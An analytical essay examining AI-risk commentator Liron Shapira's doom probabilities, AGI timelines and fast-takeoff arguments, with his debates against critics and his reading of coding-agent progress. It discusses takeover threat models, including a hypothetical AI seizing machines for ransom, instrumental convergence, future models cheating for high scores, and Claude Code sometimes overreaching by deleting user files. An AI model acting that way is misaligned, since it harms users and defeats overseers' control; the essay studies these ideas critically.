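# Liron Shapira on AI timelines, intelligence above the human level, and fast takeoff

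## Who Shapira is and what he predicts

Liron Shapira is a software entrepreneur who hosts Doom Debates, an online show about whether artificial intelligence will destroy humanity's future. He puts the chance of that at about one in two. He has programmed since he was nine. In December 2023, when he gave the interview he later released as *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, he was running a counselling startup called Relationship Hero. His view of AI comes mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who began warning in the 2000s that machines smarter than humans would probably kill everyone. Shapira came across Yudkowsky's blog posts in 2007 as a 20-year-old student. Two years later, he went to Yudkowsky's house once a week for about eight weeks to sit beside him and keep him writing, as he recalls in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, a mid-2025 joint episode with the podcast The Bayesian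 Conspiracy. For a long time he assumed the danger was decades off, but ChatGPT changed his mind. He started the show in 2024. Its mission, according to *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, is to lower the probability of doom through public debate.

He still agrees with Yudkowsky on "just about everything of import", but he is less certain. When the 2023 interviewer put Yudkowsky's probability of doom at 99.5%, Shapira took that as the probability if Yudkowsky's theory is right, and said his own figure allows more for the chance that he doesn't know what he is talking about.

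### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the mental work humans can. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. A timeline is a forecast of when either will arrive. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. Foom is an abrupt takeoff in which an AI repeatedly improves itself.

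Shapira prefers to ask whether AIs can steer outcomes better than the best humans can, a test that avoids the word "intelligence". His example in 2025 was an AI that talks an untrained worker through a construction job over earphones. He argued that an AI directing many workers across many trades, and also setting the strategy, would at some point run a space programme better than any human could. On 6 June 2026 at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley where he debated anyone who wanted to, Shapira argued that "godlike" superintelligence will arrive. He explained the term by imagining someone from the year zero looking at what human society will have built by 2046.

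P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, which for Shapira includes more than extinction. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, an interview he gave about two weeks after LessOnline, he defines it as the permanent loss of more than 99% of the value the future could have held, and adds that a cleaner definition might be a future with less value than the present. The probability is a degree of belief about an event that has never happened before, and he admits it is rough. In 2023 he said one could just as well write his 50% as "10 to 90". He defends giving a number by arguing that almost anyone who considers the ways AI could go wrong will agree that 0.01% is too low, and that a person who has to make decisions needs some higher figure. By 2026 he did not object when a guest said 12%. He says 50% partly to show how wrong he thinks people who say 0.01% are, so any calculation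 that uses his figure is also rough.

### The first two stops on the Doom Train

Shapira sorts the people who disagree with him by which step of his argument they reject, a scheme he calls the Doom Train. Each stop is a claim that lets a person who accepts it get off before reaching a high P(doom), and anyone who rejects all the claims rides to the end. The version he used in June 2025 had eleven stops. The first is that AGI is not coming soon, and the second is that AI cannot go far beyond human intelligence. Later stops include the claims that intelligence brings moral goodness, that AI will improve at a manageable pace, and that engineers can make a superintelligence want what its makers want. The economist Robin Hanson gets off at the first stop because, in Shapira's telling, Hanson can well imagine another century without superintelligence.

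Liam Robins, a student who debated Shapira that month, assigned a probability to each stop in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025). He gave the first claim a 15% chance of being true, taking "soon" to mean by 2040 and AGI to mean AI that outperforms humans at all significant cognitive tasks. He gave the second claim a 1% chance, arguing that the smartest human is no more likely to be at the limit of intelligence than the fastest sprinter is to be at the limit of speed.

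Multiplying the chances that the two claims are false (0.85 × 0.99) leaves about 84% of the probability still on the train. The later stops took Robins down to about 31%. He then discounted that figure by more than a factor of ten, to below 3%, largely out of deference to other people's opinions, above all those of superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. In August 2026 he published an update, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. He still expected AGI by 2040 and still found the second claim implausible, and most of the rise in his P(doom) came from reducing the discount. Shapira's case depends on both of his claims about capability, but most of Robins's disagreement with him was about other things. A person can therefore accept nearly everything Shapira believes about capability and still come out far below his 50%.

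### The dated forecasts

| Date and occasion | Probability of doom | Related forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, Theo Jaffee Podcast | 50% by 2040; about 60%, maybe 70%, by 2060 | |
| Mid-2025, The Bayesian Conspiracy | 50% by 2040; about 75% if superhuman AI is certain to arrive | AGI most likely in 1 to 15 years, maybe 20 or 30 |
| 6 June 2026, LessOnline debate | | Superintelligence within ten years counts as "soon", by 2050 as "pretty soon" |
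| About two weeks later, Team Futurism podcast | 50% by 2050; about 40% by the early 2030s | 10% chance of foom in the next year, maybe two |

The 2026 figures imply a much higher yearly risk before the early 2030s than after. If "the early 2030s" means 2032, a 40% chance of doom by then leaves a 60% chance of surviving the six years from 2026. That corresponds to a constant yearly risk of 1 − 0.60^(1/6), or about 8%. Over the next 18 years, to 2050, the chance of having survived falls only from 60% to 50%, which corresponds to 1 − (0.50/0.60)^(1/18), or about 1% a year for a world that has survived so far. Moving the first date to 2030 raises the early rate to about 12%, and moving it to 2033 lowers it to about 7%, while the later rate stays near 1%. This later rate is about the same as the yearly chance he gives to a nuclear war that throws humanity back to the Stone Age.

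This follows from something Shapira said in 2023, though it looks odd for someone who expects AI to keep improving. He said that past 2060 he would have to ask why AI had not foomed yet, and that a long delay "starts undermining my assumptions". He treats each year without a foom as evidence that the theory behind his forecast is wrong, or that people have managed to slow down.

Shapira's move from 50% by 2040 to 50% by 2050 is nearly what his 2023 view implies once it is updated for the world having survived to mid-2026. His 2023 figures work out at about a 4% chance of doom a year up to 2040 and 1% a year after that. Removing the two and a half years already survived leaves about 44% by 2040 and 50% by 2050, so the later date doesn't show that he had come to expect a longer wait. He probably didn't do this calculation, since he deals in round numbers and was still saying "50% by 2040" in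 2025. His view of the early 2030s changed more. The 2023 figures, adjusted in the same way, give about a 21% chance of doom by 2032, and in 2026 he said 40%.

These forecasts of doom date superintelligence only indirectly. The doom he predicts requires superhuman AI, so such AI must be at least as likely by a given year as doom is. His 75% figure from 2025, the chance of doom if superhuman AI is certain, allows a closer guess. Combined with his 50% overall chance of doom by 2040, it implies that the chance of superhuman AI by 2040 is 0.50/0.75, or about two in three. That fits his comment in the same conversation that most of the good half of his forecast consists of worlds that pause AI or never get superintelligence. If he still held to 75% in June 2026, his 40% chance of doom by the early 2030s would imply slightly better than even odds of superhuman AI by then.

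### Whose dates he borrows

Shapira claims no special insight into timing. In 2025 he pointed to Metaculus, a forecasting site where, by his account, users then expected AGI in 2031 or 2032, and to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI reaches and passes human level within a few years. A year later he called AI 2027 "as good a guess as any". At LessOnline, when a challenger said that superintelligence would not come before 2032, he replied that 2032 was soon enough for him. Another challenger objected that AI 2027 forecast a superhuman coder, far short of a godlike mind. Shapira answered that timeline forecasters were doing a good job, that five or ten years of uncertainty remained either way, and that a few years were not worth arguing over.

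Forecasters disagree, though, so it matters which ones he means. The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027, moved its dates earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. Its forecasters all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked AI experts and superforecasters when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens within the century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

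The two groups are forecasting different milestones, neither of which is doom. The difference in wording cannot explain the gap of about two decades between their dates, because beating top experts is harder than beating the 90th percentile, yet the group with the harder test has the earlier date. Timing may explain some of the gap, since the institute polled its panel in April and May and AI made fast progress over the following months. Shapira's early-2030s figure is much closer to the AI Futures Project's date. By his usage, the institute's medians would still be "pretty soon", though not "soon".

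Shapira disagrees with the superforecasters even more about risk. Robins reports in his 2026 update that the median superforecaster in a survey the institute ran that year gave a 0.88% chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Shapira's doom is a different event, since a future can lose most of its value without deaths on that scale, but the difference in definition is unlikely to explain a gap of more than fiftyfold. Robins gives the superforecasters 60% of the weight in his own estimate. He doesn't give them more, partly because they had given only a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

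Shapira can be relaxed about dates because the claim he cares about is conditional: once AIs steer outcomes better than the best humans, doom is likely. He told The Bayesian Conspiracy that ten years of little progress would make him push back his timelines but not change the conditional claim. AI that had plainly passed the threshold without doom following would start to undermine that claim. In 2023 he also said he would be reassured for a couple of decades by a finding that progress depended on making data centres a thousand times larger, or ideally a million.

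### A forecast that failed

One of Shapira's dated predictions has already failed. In 2023, after friends told him they had laid people off because chatbots could do most of the work, he predicted that the US unemployment rate would rise by at least two percentage points by the middle of 2025, from roughly 4% to 6%. The rise did not happen. In mid-2025 he brought this up himself and said he had "definitely got proven wrong", but he did not change his view. He gave the prediction two more years, and said it might take three, four or five but felt more like one or two.

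The failed prediction was about AI's effect on jobs, which can lag well behind AI's capabilities, so it is only weak evidence against his view of capability. It is stronger evidence of how he handles a missed deadline. He was open about the failure, but he kept the mechanism and moved the date, as he says he would do with AGI if progress stalled. The two-year extension ends in mid-2027, and the five-year one in mid-2030.

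## Why he expects AI to pass humans by far, and quickly

Shapira usually makes three claims together: intelligence far above the human level is possible, the route to it is short, and people will find that route soon. In the December 2023 interview, Theo Jaffee granted that there is clearly room above humans and asked whether getting there would be straightforward. Shapira called the existence of that room "my confident position" and the route "probably pretty straightforward". He claims no special insight into dates. He is most confident in the first claim and least confident in the third, and the evidence for them weakens in the same order.

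### The ceiling

Shapira uses two idealised machines to describe the upper limit of intelligence. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined around 2000, is a mathematical description of a perfect learner and planner. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far and weights each n-bit program by 2^(−n), so a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward across all those programs. The second machine, an outcome pump, takes a desired outcome and returns the action most likely to bring it about. It is at the top of Shapira's scale because he measures intelligence by how well a system turns goals into actions.

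Shapira calls AIXI "computationally infeasible", and it is mathematically impossible for a computer of any size to run it exactly. So no real machine could close the whole gap between humans and AIXI, and the size of that gap doesn't show how far past humans a real machine could get. AIXI is good evidence that logic sets no limit near the human level, but physics or the amount of computation required might still set one.

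Shapira's second argument for a high ceiling is that humans are slow to find ideas they can easily understand. He told Jaffee that someone in the year 1800 could have followed the theory of relativity if a teacher had explained it. But part of the delay was a wait for evidence. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley did not run their experiment until 1887, when they failed to find the effect that physicists expected the Earth's motion to have on the speed of light. Physicists then had this key result for 18 years before Einstein published special relativity in 1905, which is still a long time but much shorter than Shapira's example suggests. Shapira accepts that the experiment helped, but says it had few possible outcomes, which suggests that a better mind could have worked out in advance what each would mean.

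Of the ways AI could surpass humans, speed is the hardest to dispute. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that a human's information throughput is about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in at least a billion. A machine that reasoned no better than a physicist, but a thousand times faster, would do 18 years of thinking in under a week, though it would still have to wait for experiments.

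### The route

Shapira draws on evolution to explain how AI could pass humans. He argues that a blind process produced human intelligence within a few steps of the other apes. The instructions fit in a small amount of genetic information, and brain regions can take on whatever job is needed, so he doubts that the underlying algorithm is complicated. He adds that human heads would have kept growing if larger ones had been easier to give birth to and to feed. The argument is older than language models. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an online chapter from 2011, describes human ability as an accidental marker set by limits on evolution, such as slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal.

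The point about genetic information holds up. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes for the whole body. But a short recipe can be very hard to find. A random 20-character password takes seconds to type but would take longer than the age of the universe to guess. Animals with nervous systems also evolved for hundreds of millions of years before apes appeared, and the last few steps built on all of that. The genome is therefore evidence that the recipe is short once someone knows it, but only weak evidence that anyone will find it soon.

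Shapira's premise that the birth canal limited brain size is shakier. Anthropologists call the conflict between a baby's large head and a pelvis suited to walking upright the "obstetrical dilemma". Shapira says there is "a lot of evidence" that it limited brain size, but Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* says only that anthropologists have speculated about the idea. A rival explanation holds that the timing of birth depends more on the mother's energy supply than on her pelvis. The human brain also roughly triples in size after birth, so the pelvis limits the newborn's head much more directly than the adult's brain. Shapira's argument still holds against most of these objections because he also names metabolism as a limit. An adult brain uses about a fifth of the body's resting energy, and neither limit applies to a machine.

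Larger heads might not have helped much. According to the Scientific American article, adding neurons or speeding up their signals would soon have run into physical limits even without the birth canal. A summary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *The Limits of Intelligence*, notes that this applies to brains made of neurons, not machines made of other materials. If the article is right, Shapira is wrong about how far human brains could have grown, but that doesn't undermine his conclusion about machines.

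### A nearly smooth ball, and a shortage of power

At LessOnline in June 2026, a challenger named Igor argued that humans might already be near the limit of intelligence, like a ball that is almost perfectly smooth and has only a few levels of polish left. He also pointed out that AI's gains look steady only on a logarithmic scale, where each further step multiplies the electricity needed, so training a godlike AI might require more power than the Earth has available.

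Shapira responded to the second objection by asking Igor about the human brain, which runs on 20 watts (in 2024 he had said 12). A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains at 20 watts, or 83 million at 12. Igor replied that nobody yet knew how to build anything so efficient, and that he was talking about the power needed for training. The brain also uses little energy for training. Twenty years at 20 watts comes to about 3.5 megawatt-hours, which a one-gigawatt site uses in 13 seconds, though this leaves out the long evolutionary search that produced the genome.

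These numbers show that physics allows a human-level mind to learn and run on very little power. They don't show how to build one, or how much power a mind far above the human level would need. Shapira conceded as much when he said that for an AI trained in 2026, "maybe power would be the limit". He then argued that efficiency would keep improving, just as solar panels now capture sunlight better than leaves do, and that a naive extrapolation of current trends gets there "really quick". This part of his argument relies on a trend in hardware and software rather than on the brain's efficiency.

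*Brain Efficiency*, an essay on how close the brain is to the physical limit of energy efficiency, argues that if the brain is about a million times less efficient than physics allows in practice, computer hardware should have roughly a millionfold improvement still to come. If the brain is near the limit, machines can surpass it only with better algorithms or more power. Even then, a company that matched the brain's efficiency could run tens of millions of human-level minds at one site.

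The audience voted to move on before Shapira got to the smooth-ball argument. He had answered it well in 2023, when Jaffee asked whether an AI could do anything that a human with unlimited time and memory could not. The best reason to think that nothing could be fundamentally smarter than a human is that a person with enough paper can carry out any computation by following rules. Shapira's example was five-dimensional polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of polygons and cubes. He said he could learn some theorems about them and push symbols around, but then "I just become an implementation layer of a smarter algorithm". The insight would be in the algorithm. People also don't have unlimited time, so the argument works only if one ignores how long the work takes.

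In chess, the gap between human and machine skill has been measured. People had studied the game for centuries, yet AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, became far better than the best human players. Human play had been well short of the best possible. But chess has exact rules, and a program can play millions of practice games at no risk.

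### What thinking cannot reach

The physical world offers no such practice. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz who used to write physical simulations, argues that this stops AI from getting far ahead. In his view, acting in the world requires simulating it, and much of it is chaotic, so tiny errors grow until the prediction is useless. This is why forecasters cannot predict the weather more than about 15 days ahead. A system that has to learn the rules from data needs even more computing power than a simulation written by someone who already knows them. He concludes that AI remains another useful kind of software, with the same limits as the rest.

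In *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, a 2024 episode that he re-released in 2026, Shapira responded to a recording of Casado on another podcast, so Casado couldn't answer him. Shapira argued that an agent can set aside the parts of the world it can't predict and work with the rest. He can't predict where the air molecules in his house will go, for example, but he can still walk to the kitchen for a snack. In his view, understanding something means having a model of its large pieces and how they interact, which takes far less computing than simulating every atom.

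The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had raised a harder case in that episode, asking Casado to imagine an AI that learned how genes and proteins interact and could predict what a change to a cell would do. Shapira thinks such an AI is likely, because a gene that works in a parent usually works in the child, and evolution could not have improved cells through small mutations unless they had a lot of regular structure. An explanation of why one piece of a cell works might run to 50 pages, which is too long for human working memory but not for a machine's. Casado said that if models turned out to handle such systems better than ordinary simulation can, he would be "100% with you".

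Shapira's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, since people do act well in a chaotic world without simulating it. But the example of walking to the kitchen shows only ordinary human competence, not how much more a better mind could achieve using the predictable parts of the world.

The commentator Richard Hanania, who later debated Shapira, argued in February 2023 that most problems are either too easy or too hard for extra intelligence to help. Marginal Revolution's *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* (2023) reprinted the passage with approval. Hanania wrote that a person with an IQ of 120 would say something more sensible about how the United States could bring democracy to China than a person with an IQ of 80, but he doubted that someone with an IQ of 160 would do better than the person with 120. He said the same of predicting world GDP in 2250. As an extreme case, he thought no amount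 of intelligence could make Xi Jinping resign, move to America and dream of playing cornerback for the Kansas City Chiefs, "at least on the scales we're used to".

This objection applies even to an outcome pump. The pump returns the best available action, which may still have almost no chance of working. But Hanania's examples all concern distant forecasts or the choices of people and states that nobody controls. In the Casado episode, Shapira describes intelligence as finding a rare good option among an enormous number of bad ones. That ability helps most where solutions exist and people have searched only a small part of the space, as in designing drugs or writing software. Intelligence could help little with most problems and still be decisive if it helped greatly with a few. The problem that matters most for Shapira's forecast of speed is designing a better AI.

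### From a lead to a takeoff

Shapira thinks that once an AI is better than humans at reaching goals, foom follows "almost by logical definition". Greater ability helps with nearly any goal, so a system that is good at choosing useful steps will choose to improve itself or build a better successor. People have the same reason to improve themselves, but they cannot easily alter their own brains. He told Jaffee that humanity is carrying out its own "slow foom" by building AI.

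He has two reasons to expect AI to pass humans quickly. One is that ideas would spread from one part of a single AI to another in under a millisecond, while people have to publish and teach. He used this argument in 2024 against the economist Robin Hanson, who credits progress to culture more than to individual minds. The other is that a runaway AI would not run out of fuel as a nuclear explosion does. In *Liron's 700% Productivity Increase, Bernie & AOC's Datacenter Ban*, a livestream of 25 March 2026, he said it would meet no such limit short of the edge of the visible universe. A caller named EJJ suggested that overfitting would be a limit, because automated research tends to get better at scoring well on its own measure of progress while real progress stalls. Shapira said "Right" and ended the call. Even without overfitting, the time it takes to build chip factories and power plants limits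 how fast an AI can improve, though it may not limit how far the AI eventually gets.

The logical argument establishes that the loop exists but not how strong it is, because an AI has the same reason to improve itself whether its progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose an AI's capability first doubles in one year. Ten doublings would make it about a thousand times more capable. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, because the smarter AI works faster, all ten take about two years. If each takes the same time, they take ten years. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, because the easy discoveries are gone, they take about 26 years.

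In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading defences of rapid self-improvement assume growth without giving good reason to expect it. Progress can become harder to sustain, as it did with computer chips. Their capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies put vastly more people and money into the research, whose productivity fell by a factor of 18 on one leading estimate. Casado made the same point in passing in 2024, when he complained about people who draw an arrow from a box back to itself and call it a virtuous cycle without checking for diminishing returns. This was the most important objection in the episode, but Shapira said the remark was too muddled to respond to.

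### The Icarus curve

Shapira's claims about speed have become more careful. In the March 2026 livestream he said of foom, "I'm not necessarily predicting that", though he thought it likely. He was more confident in a weaker prediction, that AI will eventually become powerful and fast enough to transform the world at an unprecedented rate, "even if it takes 10 whole years". Growth with a constant doubling time would satisfy this weaker prediction. Earlier in the same stream, when his producer asked whether the takeoff had begun, he said "obviously yes". He was using "takeoff" loosely, since he also said that AI could not yet build a company as well as he could.

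Three months later, on the Team Futurism podcast, Shapira called his economic forecast the Icarus curve, after the figure in Greek myth who flew too near the sun and fell. In this forecast, life keeps getting better as AI improves, until AI can steer outcomes from start to finish better than people can, and then it collapses. He said today's systems are conveniently limited because they stall and need a person to give the next instruction. Nobody can tell one to make a billion dollars with no human input. When that limit disappears, he expects "something will snap discontinuously".

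A sharp break is compatible with a ten-year climb, because the Icarus curve tracks how well things go for humanity. AI's capability could rise smoothly the whole time and pass the level at which people lose control. The forecast is hard to test in advance. Shapira says nobody can predict the break from the trend so far, so on his view even a long run of good years is only slight evidence against the forecast.

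### What still needs people

If the break depends on AI working without people, the most useful evidence is how much of AI research still needs people. The LessOnline challenger who thought a superhuman coder would be far short of a godlike mind pointed out that current agents are very uneven, and that writing code is different from making scientific discoveries. Shapira's reply addressed dates and did not rebut the point.

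Shapira's own work as a programmer gives some support to both him and the challenger. In the March 2026 livestream, he said that Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, had made him "700% faster" at his day job, meaning about seven times as fast. He had been using it heavily for only a few weeks, and this is the kind of sudden change he expects. But he was still choosing the tasks and correcting the results, as the challenger would expect. His figure is also one person's impression of ordinary software work, so it is weak evidence about research.

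He expects the human part to shrink. Whenever he corrected the agent, he felt that a few more instructions at the start would have made the correction unnecessary. The strongest counterargument he knew was that the next generation of AI will need a different learning algorithm. His guess, which he called an intuition, was that today's AI could still find one by doing a lot of slower, lower-quality thinking about how to build its successor.

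The effect of faster coding on research depends on how much of research is coding. If coding takes half the time and becomes seven times faster, research as a whole goes only 1.75 times faster. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job goes 1/(1 − s) times faster. That limits the speedup to 2 times at a share of 50%, 10 times at 90%, and 100 times at 99%. Most of the acceleration comes when the last human tasks disappear, which is a better reason to expect a late and sudden change than the story of Icarus. But even one task that AI can't speed up limits the whole job. If judging research proposals and waiting for experiments together took a tenth of the original time, research could never go more than ten times faster, however quickly AI did everything else.

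## How he reads progress in language models

Shapira learned to fear AI from arguments about machines that search for whatever action works best. Language models instead became useful by learning to predict human text. By 2026 they could do much of a programmer's job without becoming the runaway problem-solver he had in mind. He has been fairly open about which parts of this surprised him.

### A script that sends back money

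In December 2023, nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Theo Jaffee asked Shapira whether the success of such models had changed his view of the risk. Shapira admitted to "an element of surprise". He thought GPT-4, which worked mostly with words, needed prompts fairly close to something in its training text, yet could do a lot without being fully general. He compared it to an aircraft, which can do plenty of interesting flying inside the atmosphere, whereas getting around the universe takes a rocket.

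He proposed to tell the two apart by asking the model for a shell script (a file of commands that a computer runs in order) that would rent a server from Amazon, put up a website that makes money, and send the money back. GPT-4 could not write one, and he said this was "precisely why GPT-4 is not yet at the danger level". An AI that could write the script would have to solve many different problems without help. If it were good enough, it would also find that a program that improves itself, or takes over other machines and demands a ransom, could earn more than an honest website.

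Jaffee asked whether an AI could pass the test and still be harmless. Shapira allowed for a middle period, perhaps with GPT-5, when an AI might earn a little money, as a hard-working amateur does, without threatening Google or Shopify. This makes the test much less useful, because a script that earns $50 a month passes the test as he worded it, but by his own account that would show little.

In 2024 Shapira said more generally that he tracked the breadth and depth of AI's optimization power, whereas Robin Hanson would count the jobs it replaces. Depth is how well a system finds actions that bring about a chosen outcome, and breadth is how many domains it can do this in. His example of depth in a single domain was a car from the robotaxi company Waymo. If something blocks its route, it finds another way to the destination, but it can do nothing except drive. GPT-4 was broad and mostly shallow,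 and the system Shapira fears is both broad and deep. But the measure has no units, so there is no way to add ability in driving to ability in contract law, and two people can watch the same year of progress and disagree about how much closer the danger has come.

### "Seven of me"

When Shapira said in March 2026 that takeoff had begun, his main evidence was his own work with Claude Code. He called that work "700% faster," explaining that there were now "seven of me" at his company. Seven times the output is 600% faster, a minor slip that shows how rough the figure is. He kept five conversations with the agent open at once, and found the change so strange that he put the chance that he had dreamt it at 2%.

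Programmers have misjudged how much AI speeds up their work before. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

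METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and people running several agents at once were hard to time.

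Working seven times as fast means taking 86% less time. The most favourable end of METR's range for the returning developers was 38% less time, or about 1.6 times as fast. Part of the difference may be real, since METR started collecting data before the models Shapira was using came out, and he could choose jobs that suited the agent. By March 2026 there was little reason to doubt that AI was speeding him up. But the first trial showed that programmers can sincerely believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down, so his impression isn't enough to support the sevenfold figure.

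### The turkey and the pennies

Claude Code also led Shapira to his main concession. He had expected an AI this good at pursuing goals to "run wild" because of instrumental convergence, the idea that nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. EJJ, the caller who raised overfitting in the same livestream, gave the example of a robot sent out for coffee. It could take over the world and ban cars to avoid being run over, or it could just cross the road. Like the robot that just crosses the road, Claude Code generally does the job and stops, though it sometimes goes too far, for instance by deleting something the user wanted. Shapira agreed that "we did better than what I was afraid of".

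Shapira counts each day without an AI disaster as only weak evidence for the optimists, and he compared the situation to that of a turkey that is still alive because Thanksgiving hasn't come yet. He thinks Claude has stayed under control more because it lacks the ability to do otherwise than because it is unwilling to. He will revise his views substantially when an AI still does no harm even though it can outperform him at building a company, or at working for many days on a software product with many thousands of lines of code.

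In 2023 Shapira told Jaffee that he would make a "massive update" if an AI became a better chief executive and general problem-solver than a human and did not foom. He set this threshold more than two years before he needed it to account for Claude Code's good behaviour, so the test is fair in that respect.

His argument is weaker when he says that everything below the threshold is only slight evidence. Suppose he gave his theory a 50% chance of being right, and that an AI as capable as Claude Code had a 50% chance of running wild if his theory was right and no chance if the rival theory was. Claude Code's calm behaviour should then cut his confidence in the theory to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.50), or 33%. If the chance of running wild under his theory had been only 10%, his confidence would fall just to 47%. A small update therefore makes sense only if he had barely expected trouble at this level.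 But he said he "would have told you" that it would happen, which sounds like at least even odds. The turkey comparison doesn't support him either, because it assumes that a Thanksgiving is coming, which is the point in dispute.

The threshold is also vague, because Shapira doesn't say who would judge whether the AI's company is better than his, or how long the AI would have to stay harmless. In 2023 he found the result that would change his mind "hard for me to even describe coherently", because on his theory an AI that capable would foom almost by definition. If a docile AI built a better company, he could still decide that the AI wasn't really better at reaching goals.

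The amount of money in Shapira's examples has also grown, from a website's income in 2023 to a whole company in March 2026 and a billion dollars in June, when he called current models "a country of conveniently neutered geniuses". By March he had already heard of someone whose AI made $100,000 selling an e-book. That is consistent with his middle period, but the script no longer marks the start of danger.

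Shapira told EJJ that more capable agents would use more resources and pursue their goals more aggressively. This expectation could be tested before anyone reaches the threshold. If agents took on much longer jobs and overreached less often, that should count as more than slight evidence against his view.

### Byrnes and the next algorithm

Of the guests on Doom Debates, Steven Byrnes has the best argument against Shapira's reading. Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AGI safety at the Astera Institute, is more pessimistic than Shapira and puts the chance of doom at about 90%. But he expects it to come from a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, and he explained why on the show a few weeks before the March livestream.

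Byrnes argues that language models get most of their ability from imitation. In pre-training, a model reads tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of text and learns to predict what comes next. Companies then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a right answer. He thinks this adds little, because a long attempt yields only one bit of information, right or wrong, while pre-training supplies far more. He cited a finding that if a model gets an answer on its first try after this training, the untrained version would usually have found it within a thousand tries. Picking one option in a thousand takes about ten bits, since 2^10 is 1,024, whereas he estimates that pre-training supplies hundreds or thousands.

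Byrnes thinks imitation fails when there is nothing to imitate. People in 30,000 BC had no textbooks, yet their descendants invented mathematics and science, building each idea on earlier ones, because brains keep changing as they learn. A language model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay fixed while it works, so any new idea has to fit in its context window, the text it can process at once. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore and no new data, and he doubts that they would build up new knowledge as humans did. He argues that retraining the models on their own conclusions would not solve this, because they would lock in their mistakes and build on them. He expects a different learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, to succeed and to go from obscurity to superintelligence within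 about two years.

Shapira accepts much of this. He told his March audience that a new kind of training was probably coming, in which models learn from results as well as from text. He expects it to make AI more powerful and more prone to cheating, like game-playing programs that find a shortcut to a high score.

But he doubts that today's models need people to close the gap for them. When Byrnes said that a model can't learn from a year on the job, Shapira suggested adding a process that monitors the model, takes notes, and starts another training run every few days. He also asked what an ordinary person does that AI can't. Byrnes's answers included getting better at packing groceries, learning to steer an oddly shaped robot with a joystick, and using a programming language that its inventor had never put online. These are reasonable examples of learning on the job, but Shapira's argument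 only requires that a model help find a better learning algorithm, which it might do even if it failed at all of them.

If Byrnes is right, progress in coding agents is little help in predicting when superintelligence will arrive, because that depends on an invention whose timing nobody can predict. In Shapira's most hopeful scenario, Byrnes is right, the new algorithm takes 30 years, and friendly language models help people prepare for it. Shapira thinks that is unlikely. Byrnes's view has become harder to test. He used to say that language models would plateau, but he no longer uses that word, because he now thinks they can keep improving in some ways without ever reaching the human level in others.

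### From Erdős to the four-dimensional sphere

Open problems in mathematics test how far a model can go beyond its training text. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. In the 22 May livestream *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*, Shapira said he was "not surprised", since he had already handed much of his own thinking about code to AI. He admitted he couldn't follow the mathematics yet. He wanted to know what the physicist David Deutsch, whose followers deny that such systems create new knowledge, thought of the result. Deutsch had written "Amazing" under the mathematician Timothy Gowers's post about it, but had not answered when Shapira asked whether it was new knowledge.

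A week later, in *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance, a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom) + The "Off Switch" Debate*, Shapira tried to explain the problem, which is to place n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. The maximum is 7 pairs for five points and 18 for nine. On a large grid with a spacing of one, each point away from the edge has four neighbours one unit away. Erdős saw that a finer grid gives each point more of these neighbours. If the spacing is 1/√5, a point one step across and two steps up is √(1/5 + 4/5) = 1 away, and there are eight such points. A spacing of 1/√65 gives sixteen, because 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. More points leave room for finer grids, so the number of neighbours keeps growing, but more slowly than any fixed power of n.

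Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do significantly better than the grid. The model found a family of arrangements that does, though Shapira noted that the diagram would have to be bigger than the universe to beat the grid.

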